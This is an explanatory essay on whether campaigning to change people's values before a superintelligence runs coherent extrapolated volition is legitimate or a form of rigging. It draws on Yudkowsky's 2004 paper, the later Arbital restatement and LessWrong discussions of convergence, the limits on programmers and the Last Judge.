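# Does persuading people before coherent extrapolated volition is run count as part of it, or is it cheating?

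## What coherent extrapolated volition is, and how the question arises

Coherent extrapolated volition (CEV) is a proposal about what goal to give an artificial intelligence far more capable than any human. In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004), the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed that such an AI should do what humanity would agree on wanting if people knew more, thought faster, were more the people they wished to be, and had grown up farther together. The AI would start from a model of actual people and estimate what they would want under those conditions, a step known as extrapolation.

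The approach is deliberately indirect. Programmers who wrote their own values into the machine would also lock in their mistakes, and Yudkowsky did not think that he or anyone else was wise enough to draw up a list of values for it. Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, a later restatement that Yudkowsky and others last updated in August 2023, gives the example of the ancient Greeks, who would have told such a machine to promote glorious deaths in battle.

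The extrapolation begins from people as they are, so anyone who changes those people beforehand may change where it ends. The starting population is those people, with the beliefs and values they hold when the extrapolation begins. Early persuasion is any deliberate attempt to change what they believe or value before then. It can look like an ordinary part of how humanity makes up its mind, but it can also look like rigging, which means shifting a procedure's result instead of using the procedure to learn what its designers built it to determine.

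### Volition and decision

Yudkowsky explains volition with an example of two boxes, one of which holds a diamond. Fred wants the diamond and asks for box A because he guesses it is there, but it is in box B. In Yudkowsky's usage, Fred's decision is for box A but his volition is for box B, since he would have asked for B had he known where the diamond was. A helper who gives him box A has done what he asked without really helping him. One can describe the failure by saying that Fred will be disappointed, that he will predictably wish he had chosen otherwise, or that he wanted "the box containing the diamond" all along and "box A" was only his guess at which one that was.

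The diamond is an easy case because the Fred who knows where it is differs so little from the Fred who doesn't. Yudkowsky then imagines Fred as a hunter-gatherer who has never heard of artificial intelligence, and asks him what the code of a benevolent AI should look like. Fred would need years of education before he could answer, and Yudkowsky concedes that different possible futures of the same Fred would probably write different AIs. Even so, today's Fred already has some relevant wishes. He may not know what a paperclip or a solar system is, but he would not want anyone to build a machine that turned the solar system into paperclips.

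A comment on *Ideal Advisor Theories and Personal CEV*, a post on the discussion forum LessWrong, illustrates the mechanics with a thirsty person who mistakes a glass of bleach for something harmless. An AI that models this person accurately will predict that they drink it. Suppose the AI can separate, within its model, what the person ultimately values from what they believe about the world. It can then replace the person's beliefs with its own better ones, keep the values the same, and run the model again. This time the modeled person picks water. The commenter admits that real human decision-making is far messier, and that extracting a coherent volition from it is not trivial.

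### The four conditions

"Knew more" covers Fred and the boxes: the AI supplies facts that people lack or have wrong.

Yudkowsky extends "thought faster" to include thinking better as well as longer. For example, someone might plan to reach a banana with an elaborate system of ropes and sticks, when another week of thought would have shown them a simple method they would prefer, using three ropes and a teddy bear.

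The phrase "were more the people we wished we were" deals with desires that people would rather not have. In Yudkowsky's example, Fred decides to kill Steve and says that Steve is a danger to others. An AI that can inspect Fred's mind finds that he hates Steve and made up the danger. It also finds that Fred believes hatred is never a reason to kill and hopes to be free of it one day. The AI predicts that, with his hatred reduced, Fred would be horrified at his plan. Yudkowsky therefore leaves the killing out of Fred's volition, using Fred's own standard of what would improve him.

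"Had grown up farther together" means that the AI should try to predict how people would go on influencing one another, including the social forces that make them kinder. Yudkowsky does not want it to extrapolate the person you would become if you made all your decisions alone in a padded cell. The AI might still judge some influences not worth extrapolating (his example is a search for the most appealing trash-talk television show). Of the four conditions, this one bears most directly on persuasion, because the extrapolation deliberately includes argument between people. Yudkowsky writes that CEV passes through "the memes we argue together", memes being ideas that spread from person to person.

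The later Arbital version lists three ways an individual could improve: more knowledge, more consideration of arguments, and more self-knowledge with some gain in self-control. The list no longer includes growing up together, and it now has a separate item for arguments.

### Distance, muddle and spread

Yudkowsky uses three rough measures, which he calls ad hoc, to judge how far to trust an extrapolation. Distance is how hard it would be to explain your volition to your present self. At short distance, you would readily agree once you heard the explanation. At medium distance, you would need long education and argument, after which the conclusion would seem obvious in retrospect. At long distance, your present self would find the conclusion incomprehensible. Muddle is self-contradiction, as when you would not want a banana if you got one tomorrow but would complain if you didn't get one.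 Spread is unpredictability, as when the AI can establish only a 30% chance that you will want a banana tomorrow.

The last term can be confusing in a discussion of persuasion. "Spread" here means the AI's uncertainty in its predictions, not the spreading of ideas. A belief could reach everyone on Earth and leave very little spread if the AI could confidently predict what each person would come to think of it.

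The measures matter because they limit what the AI may do. Yudkowsky wants distance and spread to weaken a positive instruction much faster than they weaken a warning. For example, if our remote future selves would probably value cheesecake hugely, for reasons nobody alive can follow, that is a poor reason to fill present lives with cheesecake but a fairly good reason to stop people from destroying existing cheesecakes. When humanity's course is unpredictable because it depends on choices people have yet to make, the AI should keep the options open and wait for people to choose.

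### Coherence and the initial dynamic

Once individual volitions have been extrapolated, they have to be combined. They cohere when many of them strongly agree and strong disagreement from others doesn't counter that agreement. This differs from a majority vote because the strength and clarity of preferences count. A weak, muddled preference in 60% of humanity might lose to a strong, clear one in 10%. Yudkowsky also wanted coherence to be easier to block than to create. The Arbital page applies this to animals. Most people would gain little from hurting animals in a world with superintelligence, so strong opposition from a small group should be enough to prevent it, provided that opposition survived extrapolation.

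The programmers write only the first version of the procedure, the initial dynamic. Its main task is to find out what procedure humanity would prefer. It may then replace itself with that procedure, which need not extrapolate anybody's volition. While writing, Yudkowsky came to think that his detailed rules on coherence belonged in a description of a pleasant world to live in, and that they should appear in the initial dynamic only if they did not make it too hard to adopt better rules later. The choice of a successor procedure also depends on wishes extrapolated from the starting population, so persuading people beforehand might affect the later rules as well as the first result.

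### A campaign ten years early

Suppose a campaigner sets out to make people care about wild animals. She argues that very many of them die painfully, soon after birth. Ten years later, when the AI begins to build its models, millions of people who had never thought about the suffering of wild animals regard it as a serious evil.

The example adapts one from *CEV*, the utilitarian writer Brian Tomasik's critique of the proposal. Tomasik wanted a movement against wild-animal suffering to succeed so that whoever built advanced AI, perhaps 50 to 100 years later, would care about the problem at least to some degree. He thought CEV would almost certainly never happen, and he only briefly discussed the objection that it might detect the campaign's influence and cancel it out.

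Wild animals make a useful test because the disagreement about them is not clearly about facts. Some people are indifferent because they have never considered how much suffering there is, and "knew more" would presumably end their indifference. But in the discussion beneath Tomasik's critique, one contributor pointed to deep ecologists, who value natural systems for their own sake. In that contributor's view, they have thought carefully about the scale of the suffering and still want nature left as it is. If the campaign only corrects beliefs, an AI working as in the bleach example would have corrected them anyway, but if it gives people a new value, the same AI would take that value as given and include it in the extrapolation.

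Whether the campaign is "part of" the extrapolation depends on what the phrase means. In the most modest sense, the campaign is part of the human history from which the extrapolation starts. This is true almost by definition, because the AI models actual minds, and the campaign will already have influenced them. Yudkowsky insists on this starting point, writing that an extrapolation must "climb the mountain of your volition from the foothills of your current self". He even liked the thought that his own details and choices would affect the result, though not in a way he could understand well enough to be tempted to manipulate his extrapolated vote. But that history also includes advertising, wartime propaganda and lies, so being part of it doesn't show that an influence was legitimate.

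A supporter of the campaign might make the more ambitious claim that it does early some of what the extrapolation would do anyway. The AI would supply facts about wild animals and have people consider the arguments, and the campaigner is already doing both, though slowly. Tomasik came to a similar view. In an update dated 2013–2014, he wrote that democracy and intellectual discussion can help to approximate CEV, although he meant discussion in general, not a campaign for one side. The supporter's claim is a prediction, and it is true only if people who knew more and had also heard the opposing arguments would have reached the views the campaign led them to.

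Finally, "part of" might mean that the campaign's result has the same authority as a conclusion of the extrapolation, so that the AI should act on what the converts now believe as though humanity had already reflected and decided. Yudkowsky denies that CEV has any moral authority, and he would feel no obligation to change his own opinions to match it. Its conclusions would have only a mandate to direct the AI. That mandate rests entirely on the four conditions, and the campaign met none of them. It took place among people of ordinary knowledge and patience, so the million conversions are evidence of what people can come to believe in ten years, not of what they would believe after the improvements.

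### The charge of cheating

Nick Tarleton's *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2010) describes the aim as a system to discover what goals people would, on reflection, want machines to have. The charge of cheating starts from this aim of discovery. If the extrapolation would have arrived at concern for wild animals anyway, a campaign to promote that concern contributes nothing to the outcome. If it would have arrived at indifference, the campaign can change the outcome only by replacing humanity's view with the campaigner's. And if it would have found no firm answer and left people to settle the matter later, the campaigner has settled it for them. She may not know which of these is true. If she thinks it 70% likely that the extrapolation would agree with her anyway, her campaign can change the conclusion only in the other 30%, where a humanity that knew more and had thought longer would not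 have taken her side on its own.

This concern remains even if she told no lies and used only sound arguments, because she still chose which sound arguments to use based on the conclusions they lead to.

Another complaint is that such persuasion is in bad faith. CEV's advocates present it as a procedure that people who disagree about morality can all accept before anyone knows the output. Arbital compares them to two honest scientists who disagree about the mass of the electron and agree to let experiment decide. Each scientist benefits from that agreement only if the other does not tamper with the apparatus. Similarly, a campaigner who publicly endorses CEV but spends ten years changing what it will take as input is relying on others to show restraint that she does not.

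The companion page, Arbital's *Extrapolated volition (normative moral theory)*, gives the example of someone considering a pill that would make him think it right to murder children. He should not reason that the murders will be all right once he has swallowed it, because the pill would change his judgement but would not make murder any less wrong. The example concerns one person, but if it extends to a whole population, the campaign did to millions of people what the pill would do to him. An extrapolation that begins afterwards describes what those altered people would want, whereas CEV was meant to consult people as they were before she started.

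## What the 2004 proposal permits and forbids

Accusing a campaigner of tampering with the process makes sense only if the proposal forbids tampering. Yudkowsky's 2004 proposal does, and he would have accepted some very unwelcome outcomes rather than break its rules. But he wrote those rules for the programmers, who would choose how the AI extrapolates people's wishes and might see the predicted result before anyone else. He wrote much less about what other people may do before the extrapolation begins.

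### Limits on the programmers

Yudkowsky calls the programmers "ordinary shmucks" who do not deserve a larger vote than anyone else. He asks them not to exert undue influence and to act as they would want someone else to act in their place. He knows that they will have a large effect whatever they do, because somebody has to write the initial dynamic and even handing the decision to humanity is a decision. But he rules out using that position to get a particular result.

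He considers a case where the temptation would be strong. Suppose only 20% of people care about kindness, even after extrapolation, and the other 80% are selfish. The majority might adopt a rule that anyone who owns computing power can do anything with it, including creating conscious beings and torturing them. The majority loses nothing by this rule, so it passes. The majority might also vote to leave the kind 20% out of the next version of the procedure.

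Yudkowsky calls this a real possibility but still refuses to alter the initial dynamic to prevent it. An extra rule would make the dynamic more complex and errors more likely, and it might exclude something that made more sense than the programmers realised. He also thinks that anyone who tampers with CEV to make it come out "right" may as well abandon it. The unaltered procedure might have reached a kinder humanity without help, and the programmers would then have overridden everyone else needlessly.

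Yudkowsky gave the same answer to Christian Rovner, a correspondent who was uncomfortable with a procedure that let a majority coerce a minority. He replied that writing a bill of rights into the initial dynamic would amount to taking over the world. If he wrote down ten rights himself, he expected to get at least three wrong. He guessed that the successor procedure would contain a bill of rights, but he wanted humanity to put it there.

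Another correspondent, Samantha Atkins, asked whether a rare individual's vision might be a better goal than the collective one. Yudkowsky disliked giving wiser and kinder people more weight, though he accepted that a majority of extrapolated volitions could choose to do it. If the programmers wrote their own definition of wisdom and had the AI look for people who met it, he would call that "taking over the world by proxy". This ban is closer to early persuasion than the others, because programmers who broke it would leave the output alone and change only whose wishes the AI consulted, much as a campaigner changes what those wishes are.

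### Off switches and the Last Judge

The programmers must not adjust a CEV that is already running, but they can stop it. They can refuse to continue, vote among themselves to shut the AI down, or appoint a Last Judge, a person who looks at the predicted outcome and can only approve it or stop it. Yudkowsky summarizes the rule as "Steering wheels are forbidden; off switches are not." He argues that refusing to go ahead leaves humanity no worse off than before. This is open to doubt because he also expected some careless project to destroy the world if nobody built a safe AI first.

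Yudkowsky is uneasy even about a veto. He imagines someone from the America of 1800 seeing the America of 2000. Many abolitionists would have recoiled from interracial marriage, and might have wondered whether ending slavery was a good idea if it led there. He is sure that something in a better future would horrify us in the same way. A Last Judge, who would hold the veto, would therefore have to be unusually tolerant, and he leaves open whether one would be needed once the theory of safe AI is finished.

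The judge can return only a 1 or a 0, and cannot ask for a little more of one thing and less of another, because that would be steering the outcome.

By that standard, a campaign to change people's values looks more like a steering wheel than an off switch, because it pushes the future in a direction someone has chosen and gives no one a way to stop a bad outcome. But Yudkowsky's sentence is about what programmers may do to a CEV they have started. The campaigner is not a programmer, and her campaign ends before the AI builds its first model.

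### Three tries

If the programmers stop the first version, Yudkowsky lets them try another. The alternatives he lists include extrapolating an idealised generic human, perhaps with an initial push towards altruism, or an imaginary civilisation of exceptionally nice people. Either would replace the starting population, which is a bigger change than any persuasion campaign could make.

Yudkowsky objects to trying acceptable versions of the extrapolation until one suits you especially well. He calls this gerrymandering, after drawing electoral districts so that a chosen party wins. He sets the limit at about three tries, which he equates to "1.6 bits of influence over the future".

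A bit is the amount of information in a choice between two equally likely options, and a choice among N such options carries log₂ N bits. Three tries give log₂ 3, or about 1.6 bits, and sixteen give log₂ 16, or 4 bits. A team that can look at sixteen outcomes and keep its favourite will usually get something much closer to its wishes than a team that can look at only three. These figures are upper limits, because choosing among sixteen versions that all led to nearly the same future would change very little.

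Yudkowsky does not treat the limit of three tries as absolute. He says it might be better to go on despite complaints of gerrymandering than to give up and let humanity perish. He also thinks a team whose first try fails should rethink its whole strategy before the second, and a team that needs more than three tries is incompetent.

He is more relaxed about a search for coherence. If one plausible definition of what humanity wants yields no answer, the AI may test another, under several conditions:

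- It looks only for coherence and applies no other test.
- It searches a small number of options.
- It accepts an adequate answer and does not hunt for the most coherent one.
- It does not force agreement where none exists.
- A Last Judge checks the answer.

In the proposal's example, the AI varies how far it extrapolates and tries two possible orders for its steps. If nothing it tries finds agreement, it concludes that humanity doesn't want anything in the relevant sense. The programmers may therefore select a procedure because it finds agreement among people, as long as they don't select it for agreeing with their own views.

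### Advice to programmers with opposite values

Yudkowsky also offers a way to work out rules that he has not written down. He begins with Dennis, who thinks that fairness requires giving Dennis the world. You may advise the programmers on how to respond to Dennis, but Yudkowsky will delete your name from your advice before he reads it. You can't tell him to give you the world, so your most useful recommendation is a general policy of ignoring people who ask for the world.

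He then supposes that al-Qaeda has programmers good enough to build a safe superintelligence. They hold all of al-Qaeda's moral views, but they are cautious and fear that their own mistakes will ruin the future of Islam. One of them suggests imagining what advice they would give an atheistic American Jew with the same task. Telling him to obey the Qur'an would be useless because he would never do it. They need advice that he could accept, and they should follow that advice themselves.

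Yudkowsky also applies the test from his side, asking what he would tell the terrorists to do and then doing it himself. He thinks they would tell him to extrapolate a version of himself that knew more and had thought longer, rather than trust his present self. Because they could not persuade him to extrapolate only Muslims, they would ask him to include the whole world. They would also want him to extrapolate quite far, hoping that everyone would eventually accept Islam. Each side ends up recommending something close to CEV, and each can hope the result will favour it.

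The test serves the wider aim of not giving people a reason to fight over the initial dynamic. Yudkowsky says he doesn't know whether two careful projects with different values would find something to fight about, but he thinks they could agree not to care as long as neither knew. He likewise would not want the al-Qaeda programmers to find out beforehand that the extrapolation makes everyone an atheist, because they might be tempted to interfere.

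### Influences that Yudkowsky accepts

The proposal doesn't require a starting point free of influence. Yudkowsky says that a bird chirping at the programmers' window, a science fiction novel or a few lines in an anime might change humanity's ultimate destiny. He began thinking about this kind of proposal himself after reading Greg Egan's novel *Diaspora*. The AI's random starting numbers could also matter, and he offers to choose them by rolling thirteen dice.

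The bird and the dice have no preferred outcome. Egan did intend to affect his readers, but presumably not to alter the output of a machine that nobody had proposed. Accepting influences like these does not commit Yudkowsky to accepting a campaign designed for the purpose. It does show that he can't object to an influence merely because it came early and had a huge effect. (How large such effects would be depends on whether different starting points lead to different ends.)

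He also values some influences that people exert on purpose. His extrapolation includes argument between people, and he lists moral argument, along with love and laughter, among the things in human nature he hopes to protect. He writes that humanity's moral ideas have improved greatly over a few thousand years, and gives the end of racial segregation on American buses as an example. Campaigners achieved this by changing people's minds, as well as through boycotts and lawsuits.

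The AI, by contrast, should not argue with people or even show them its reasoning. Yudkowsky guesses that doing so would harm them, because they might start asking it for answers when they ought to be inventing their own philosophies. This ban on persuasion is meant to leave moral argument to humans.

Finally, people have some say over which of their own desires count. Before the AI works out what kind of AI Fred's volition would want, it checks whether Fred wants a given desire included in his volition at all. This could undo some of the effects of a dishonest campaign. If a forged document made Fred hate his neighbours, he would probably not want that hatred to count once he knew about the forgery.

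But the filter works by consulting Fred, and a campaign may have changed his view of what should count. Someone sincerely converted to the cause of wild animals will want her new concern included, and may think it the best thing about her. The extrapolation may also leave out some influences, such as trash television, but this doesn't help because the AI would have to simulate those, whereas a finished campaign is already part of the minds it models.

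### Ordinary people persuading one another

Yudkowsky does not say in the paper whether members of the starting population may try to change one another's values before the extrapolation. Two remarks come close to the subject. One is his hope, mentioned earlier, that he would not understand his effect on the extrapolation well enough to be tempted to manipulate it. He calls the ends he might pursue this way "childishly chosen". He clearly disapproves, but he is describing his own temptation and does not propose a rule for others.

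The other remark is an actual rule about speech. Yudkowsky announced that anyone on SL4, a mailing list on the future of AI, who wanted to argue about what CEV would produce had to donate first to the Singularity Institute, where he worked. It cost $10 to argue for 48 hours, $50 for a month, $200 for a year, and $1,000 for the right to argue until superintelligence arrived. He charged because these arguments were fun and kept people from useful work, and he did not suggest that they might affect what CEV produced.

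One can read the proposal's silence about campaigners as permission. Yudkowsky restrains the programmers because they have a power that other people lack. A campaigner has one vote, like the people she talks to, and they can ignore her. In a passage on how people should help their friends, he writes that if Fred has heard the argument and still disagrees, "that settles it". This rules out acting for Fred against his will, but it allows trying to convince him. A general ban on persuasion would also have condemned the civil rights campaigners whose success Yudkowsky admires. It would leave the AI to extrapolate people who had stopped arguing about morality, though he wanted moral argument to be part of what it extrapolates.

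The opposite reading rests on the reasons for the rules. Yudkowsky tells Rovner that "predetermining the outcome makes it a farce". If that is why programmers must not write in a bill of rights, it is hard to see why outsiders may try to predetermine the outcome in other ways. He also wanted to avoid giving people a reason to fight over the initial dynamic, which does little good if they fight over its input instead. On this view, he was writing for people who might build the AI, and he was silent about persuasion only because he hadn't considered it. The paper was unfinished, and he left in parts that he had found obsolete within two days.

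His test can also be applied to early persuasion, although he used it only on the design of the AI. Suppose al-Qaeda's sympathisers have ten years before the extrapolation begins. Most of their opponents would not want them to spend those years forging evidence, making threats, or raising children who never hear another view, so the opponents should not do these things either. It is less clear that they would advise the sympathisers never to argue for their faith, because they would then have to stop arguing for democracy and women's equality for the same ten years, and few would be willing to. They would more likely recommend that everyone argue openly and let others answer. Under this test, some methods of early persuasion are wrong but the practice itself is not, at least among people who think their views can survive an open argument.

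*Hacking the CEV for Fun and Profit*, a LessWrong post, describes a harder case for the permissive reading, in which an outsider rigs the starting population without persuading anyone. In 2045, a week before the extrapolation begins, Dr. Evil has lost the race to build an AI, but he can scan his brain and run it as software. Since CEV gives every human equal weight, he makes a trillion copies of himself, each with one unique experience so that the AI will count them separately. The copies are so similar that they compress into very little storage. Everyone else now has less than 1% of the total weight.

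Dr. Evil breaks none of the 2004 paper's rules by copying himself, because he isn't a programmer, doesn't touch the initial dynamic, and finishes before it runs. Hardly anyone would call this legitimate, so an act isn't acceptable just because no rule forbids it. Persuasion differs from copying in an important way, since each convert was already a member of humanity with a vote and could have refused.

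In the discussion below Tomasik's critique, someone raised a similar worry about people racing to clone themselves for influence. A contributor replied that an extrapolation made from the population before the race began could change its own rules, for example by giving clones less weight. But Dr. Evil's copies would already be in the population being extrapolated, with over 99% of the weight, and would be unlikely to vote to reduce it. A successful campaign raises the same problem, because the people it converted would help decide whether its effects should count.

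### When the persuader is also the programmer

A programmer has opinions and friends like anyone else. Yudkowsky says that he is an individual with his own moral philosophy, which may not depend on what CEV concludes. If ordinary people may argue about wild animals, it would be odd to forbid the programmer writing CEV's code from doing the same.

But a programmer who campaigns has advantages that other campaigners lack. She knows how the AI will weigh preferences, so she can try to instill the convictions that count most, which under the 2004 rules are those based on strong feelings or settled philosophy, without self-contradiction. She may also influence the launch date, which would let her wait until opinion has moved her way.

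The worst case is a programmer who looks at the predicted outcome, dislikes it, stops the AI, campaigns for a few years and then runs the same code again. Each step seems to be allowed on its own, since she only uses the off switch and then talks to people, but together they let her steer the outcome by changing the population instead of the code. Under Yudkowsky's limit on tries, each run on a newly persuaded population would naturally count as another try, even if the initial dynamic never changes. A programmer who did this sixteen times could gain up to 4 bits of influence by choosing among the results, plus whatever she gains by designing each campaign to correct what she disliked in the last result.

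Yudkowsky hoped to write the initial dynamic, and he also tried to persuade people before it was run. In his exchange with Rovner, he did both in a more modest way. Rovner said that he was a libertarian and did not impose libertarianism on others. Yudkowsky urged him to go one step further and not impose it on humankind by building it into the AI. Rovner said he thought he understood, but still felt uncomfortable. Yudkowsky wanted to change Rovner's mind about the procedure and left him free to remain a libertarian, whereas a campaign about wild animals tries to win people over to a view about the result.

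### The later Arbital account

The Arbital account expands on the idea that CEV is a way of not being a jerk. If you like volcano lairs and have the AI give one to everybody, you are being a jerk to people who don't want one, even though you aren't being selfish. If you extrapolate only your friends, you are being a jerk to everyone else.

Yudkowsky and his co-editors also make an argument about bargaining. If Alice wants the AI to follow her extrapolated volition and not Bob's, she can give Carol, Dennis and Evelyn little reason to agree before anyone has computed either volition. Extrapolating everyone is the obvious choice for them all to settle on, which game theorists call a Schelling point. The page's proposal includes people who have no power to object, such as very young children and tribes who have never heard of AI. These people can't take part in a campaign to persuade others before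 the extrapolation. They keep their equal weight, but people with money and an audience can spread their own views to many others.

A reader's comment below the page disputes that equal weight is the obvious choice, because someone rich might prefer to weight people by their present influence, and someone with many children might want to count future generations. The commenter adds that equal weight would drastically cut the influence of nearly every researcher, investor and regulator involved, and that this is a strange way to avoid conflict. If that is right, these people would have the most to gain from using persuasion to regain their influence.

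The page is clearer than the 2004 paper about which moral changes count as progress. It rejects asking what civilisation will believe in a thousand years, since by then people might have accidentally blissed themselves out while modifying their own brains. It accepts only changes that would come from improved knowledge, consideration of arguments or self-knowledge. These criteria were not written to judge campaigns, but they can be used to tell better ones from worse. A campaign that informs people about the lives of wild animals and answers the objections changes their views in an accepted way, while one that relies on celebrity endorsements does not, even if it wins more converts.

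The argument against repeated tries has also changed. In 2004 the main objection was that a team would be choosing the outcome it liked. According to a note on the Arbital page, the version that finally passed after a dozen tries would probably be the first one whose remaining flaws were all hidden. The page still includes the Last Judge, a volunteer who can send the programmers only a 1 or a 0, perhaps from a room with explosives that go off on a 0, so that no other information reaches them.

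The largest departure concerns the selfish majority. Yudkowsky refused in 2004 to add anything to the initial dynamic to guard against it. The Arbital page proposes a check in several steps:

1. The AI extrapolates everyone.
2. It separately extrapolates the people who contributed to the project, weighted by how much they contributed, and gives that group a single yes-or-no vote on the result.
3. If the vote is no, it extrapolates everyone again, leaving out those parts of people's decision-making that would ignore the welfare of others if they had unchecked power.
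4. The contributors' extrapolation votes on this fallback. If it says no again, the AI shuts down.

The contributors' vote is still an off switch, though it gives them a role that ordinary people lack. The fallback goes further, since it removes part of a person from the extrapolation because of what that part would do. Yudkowsky and his co-editors defend this as poetic justice, on the grounds that anyone who thinks it acceptable to act without regard for others cannot complain when others leave that part of him out.

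The proposal also guards against strategic behaviour. If an extrapolated person worries about the contributors' check, the AI deletes the worry and continues as though it had never existed. Otherwise the check could influence the result of the extrapolation. The proposal therefore permits removing an influence that comes from anticipating the procedure, but only from simulated people reacting to the check. It has no rule about real people who prepare for CEV years in advance.

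Some animal advocates would like the AI to give animals a vote from the start, or to guarantee their protection. The page rejects both requests because the programmers have no reason to prefer the advocates' view of justice to anyone else's, and a fight over such demands could become a fight over who rules the world. An advocate must instead rely on her own extrapolated volition to use some of its bargaining strength on behalf of animals. If she persuades a million others beforehand, and their concern survives extrapolation, they will have bargaining strength to use for animals too.

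## Arguments over whether the starting point changes the result

If extrapolation leads every normal population to the same conclusions, a campaign for wild animals before CEV is run, for example, is redundant. Otherwise, such a campaign can decide the result, and anyone who says CEV will turn out well only if people hear certain ideas first is relying on something other than the extrapolation to get the answer right.

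This is awkward for someone who trusts CEV and wants to campaign before it is run. If she trusts it to correct people's errors, she has no need to correct them first. If she doesn't, her campaign depends on her own present judgement about which of their views are errors.

Most people who have argued about convergence were not thinking about campaigns. They wanted to know whether CEV has a definite answer at all.

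### What would have to converge

"Convergence" can mean several things. Write E(p) for what a person p would want after extrapolation.

- **Everyone agrees on everything.** There is a single X such that E(p) = X for every living person.
- **Everyone agrees on something.** People's extrapolated wishes differ, but they have at least one wish in common, such as that humanity should survive.
- **The starting population makes no difference.** If people had begun with other beliefs and values, the combined result would have been the same.

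Only the last of these makes early persuasion redundant, and agreement within one population doesn't establish it. Suppose missionaries convert the whole world to one religion, and the faith survives extrapolation. The extrapolated people agree almost completely, yet they might have agreed on something else if different missionaries had reached them first. In Arbital's account, the AI acts to the extent that most existing humans, once extrapolated, would predictably want the same things. That rule stops the AI from acting on a view that only a few people hold, but doesn't protect against a campaign that converts nearly everyone.

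If the AI acted only on wishes that everyone shared, a campaigner could block a wish by creating one committed opponent, but could add a wish only by winning over every holdout. CEV doesn't require unanimity, but blocking coherence is still easier than creating it, so a campaign to stop the AI from doing something would need fewer converts than a campaign to make it do something.

### The saint and the sinner

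The strongest claim of convergence comes from a LessWrong discussion that covered Forethought's *Viatopia* (2026), an essay about what humanity should aim for if it builds superintelligence. One contributor argued that CEV should give the same answer whether it starts from a saint or a sinner, provided the person is a normal member of the species. The contributor argued that society shouldn't matter either, because an AI with the right facts about human biology and the right method would reach the right answer even from a severe dystopia, while one with the wrong method would fail even in a very good society.

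The argument depends on what the AI extrapolates. On this contributor's reading of CEV, the AI sets aside the particular things people happen to want, looks for a decision procedure that human minds share, and improves it by the procedure's own standards. A campaign about wild animals changes what people think and feel about them, but it doesn't change the basic design of the human mind. If the AI uses only that design, it ignores the campaign.

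But the same contributor conceded that nobody has rigorously specified either the relevant facts about human nature or the extrapolation procedure. Under some possible procedures, the result would depend heavily on the state of society, on which individuals the AI studied, or even on their mood at the time. Genetic differences and culture might affect the outcome even under the correct procedure. The contributor was describing what CEV ought to achieve, and admitted that a working version might not achieve it.

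The 2004 paper also fits this reading only in part. Yudkowsky wants the AI to extrapolate past the errors of any particular age, but he has it start from actual minds, including whatever campaigners have put there. He also describes the people now alive as carrying "the seed complexity" of humanity's future, and thinks at least some of the key decisions are rightfully theirs. If the AI needed only the common design of human minds, it would hardly matter which people were alive.

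*Vladimir Putin’s CEV is probably not that bad* makes a weaker claim. It disputes the idea that the traits we associate with evil, such as those of a dictator or a scammer, make someone so bad at reflection that extrapolating his values would go worse than extrapolating those of a random non-human mammal or a present-day language model. One can accept this and still expect the extrapolated values of a dictator and a saint to differ greatly. Its author would rather have an AI aligned to his own values than to another person's, and admits he has no confident model of whose extrapolation would turn out well.

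Readers who disagreed objected that a cruel person might refuse to reflect, or might reflect at length and come to enjoy cruelty in more elaborate forms. CEV would extrapolate him even if he refused to reflect, but it also consults people on how they want to be extrapolated. So a persuasion campaign that taught people to distrust all reflection might do more lasting damage than one that gave them a single false belief.

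### Archimedes and the modern American

A well-known version of the convergence claim is that extrapolating Archimedes of Syracuse should give roughly the same result as extrapolating a twenty-first-century American. In *Two questions about CEV that worry me*, cousin_it recalled this as a justification for CEV. The claim seems to assume that changes in human values over the centuries have been mostly progress rather than drift. cousin_it asked for evidence of that, other than the fact that modern values are good when judged by modern values.

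One commenter replied that people use many of the same methods for moral questions as for factual ones. Since humanity has become much better at answering factual questions, those methods must have improved, and our moral answers have probably improved with them. This is a reason to expect some progress, especially where a value depends on a factual mistake. If someone supports a practice because he believes that God commands it, and there is no God, then an AI that supplies the truth removes his reason for supporting it. Some defenders of CEV expect a Catholic and an atheist to converge in just this way. (A Catholic could expect the same, with the atheist doing the moving.)

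The commenter went further and said we should reject any value that survives only through historical accident and attachment to the status quo. Another reader doubted that enough would be left to call a volition. DanArmak, also writing below cousin_it's post, gave the example of people raised to worship one god. They understand that they would worship a different god if they had been swapped at birth with a baby from another society, but they are no less devoted. The example matters for persuasion because, under the "knew more" condition, every convert would learn how she was converted. If people keep a value after learning that they got it by accident, they may also keep one after learning that a campaigner gave it to them on purpose.

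History is poor evidence about whether the starting point changes the result. If the descendants of a conquered people share the conquerors' values a hundred years later, that doesn't show that their ancestors would have adopted those values by reflecting. Modern Italians don't hold ancient Roman values, but that doesn't show that a Roman with unlimited time and knowledge would have given them up. Values have changed through conquest, schooling and trade as well as argument, and CEV would have to separate these influences.

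A defender of the Archimedes claim might say that nobody in history has had enough time to reach the answer. If Archimedes lived for a thousand years alongside the rest of humanity, thought a billion times faster and learned everything the AI knows, he would very probably reach the same answer as a modern person. Vaniver, another commenter, found this implausible, and also asked why CEV would then need any particular people. If Archimedes, a brain-damaged murderer and a chimpanzee all produce similar outputs, the inputs hardly matter. And if the AI produces that output by turning the murderer into someone like Archimedes, it could just copy Archimedes instead.

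The reply was that a chimpanzee's extrapolation would differ from a human's, because the result depends on what human minds have in common. This explains why the AI must study humans, but not why it must study all of them. If extrapolating from any human would give the same result, studying one would be enough, and the case for including everybody must rest on fairness or on caution in case convergence fails. Caution was part of Yudkowsky's reasoning. He thought different kinds of initial dynamics might all lead to essentially the same endpoint or might settle into different stable ones, and in the latter case he was content as long as humanity ended up somewhere nice to live.

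### The order in which people hear the arguments

In 2008, Marcello, a reader of Yudkowsky's essays on metaethics, objected that an extrapolation might have no definite result even for one person. Someone who hears the same arguments in a different order, or in a different mood, may trust different ones. A strong version of the objection is that you could lead a person to almost any conclusion by choosing the order of the arguments.

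Two arguments about wild animals illustrate how this might work. The first is that suffering is bad wherever it occurs. The second is that people who want to redesign nature have always underestimated its complexity. A listener who hears and accepts the argument about suffering first may take the argument about complexity as an excuse for doing nothing. A listener who hears the argument about complexity first may see the argument about suffering as one more example of the arrogance he was warned about. The two listeners would then disagree even though they had heard the same arguments.

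A campaign can therefore change the result even if it tells people only what the AI would have told them, because they hear one argument ten years before the objections to it. By the time the AI models a convert's response to those objections, she has already made friends in the movement, changed her diet and told her relatives that she was right.

Supporters of CEV can reply that an extrapolated person would know about order effects. Most people don't want their values to depend on which argument they heard first, so they would keep reflecting until they reached values that didn't. The supporter who made this reply called it a hypothesis. It is a reasonable one, since people who learn that the order of arguments swayed them can at least go back and reconsider those arguments.

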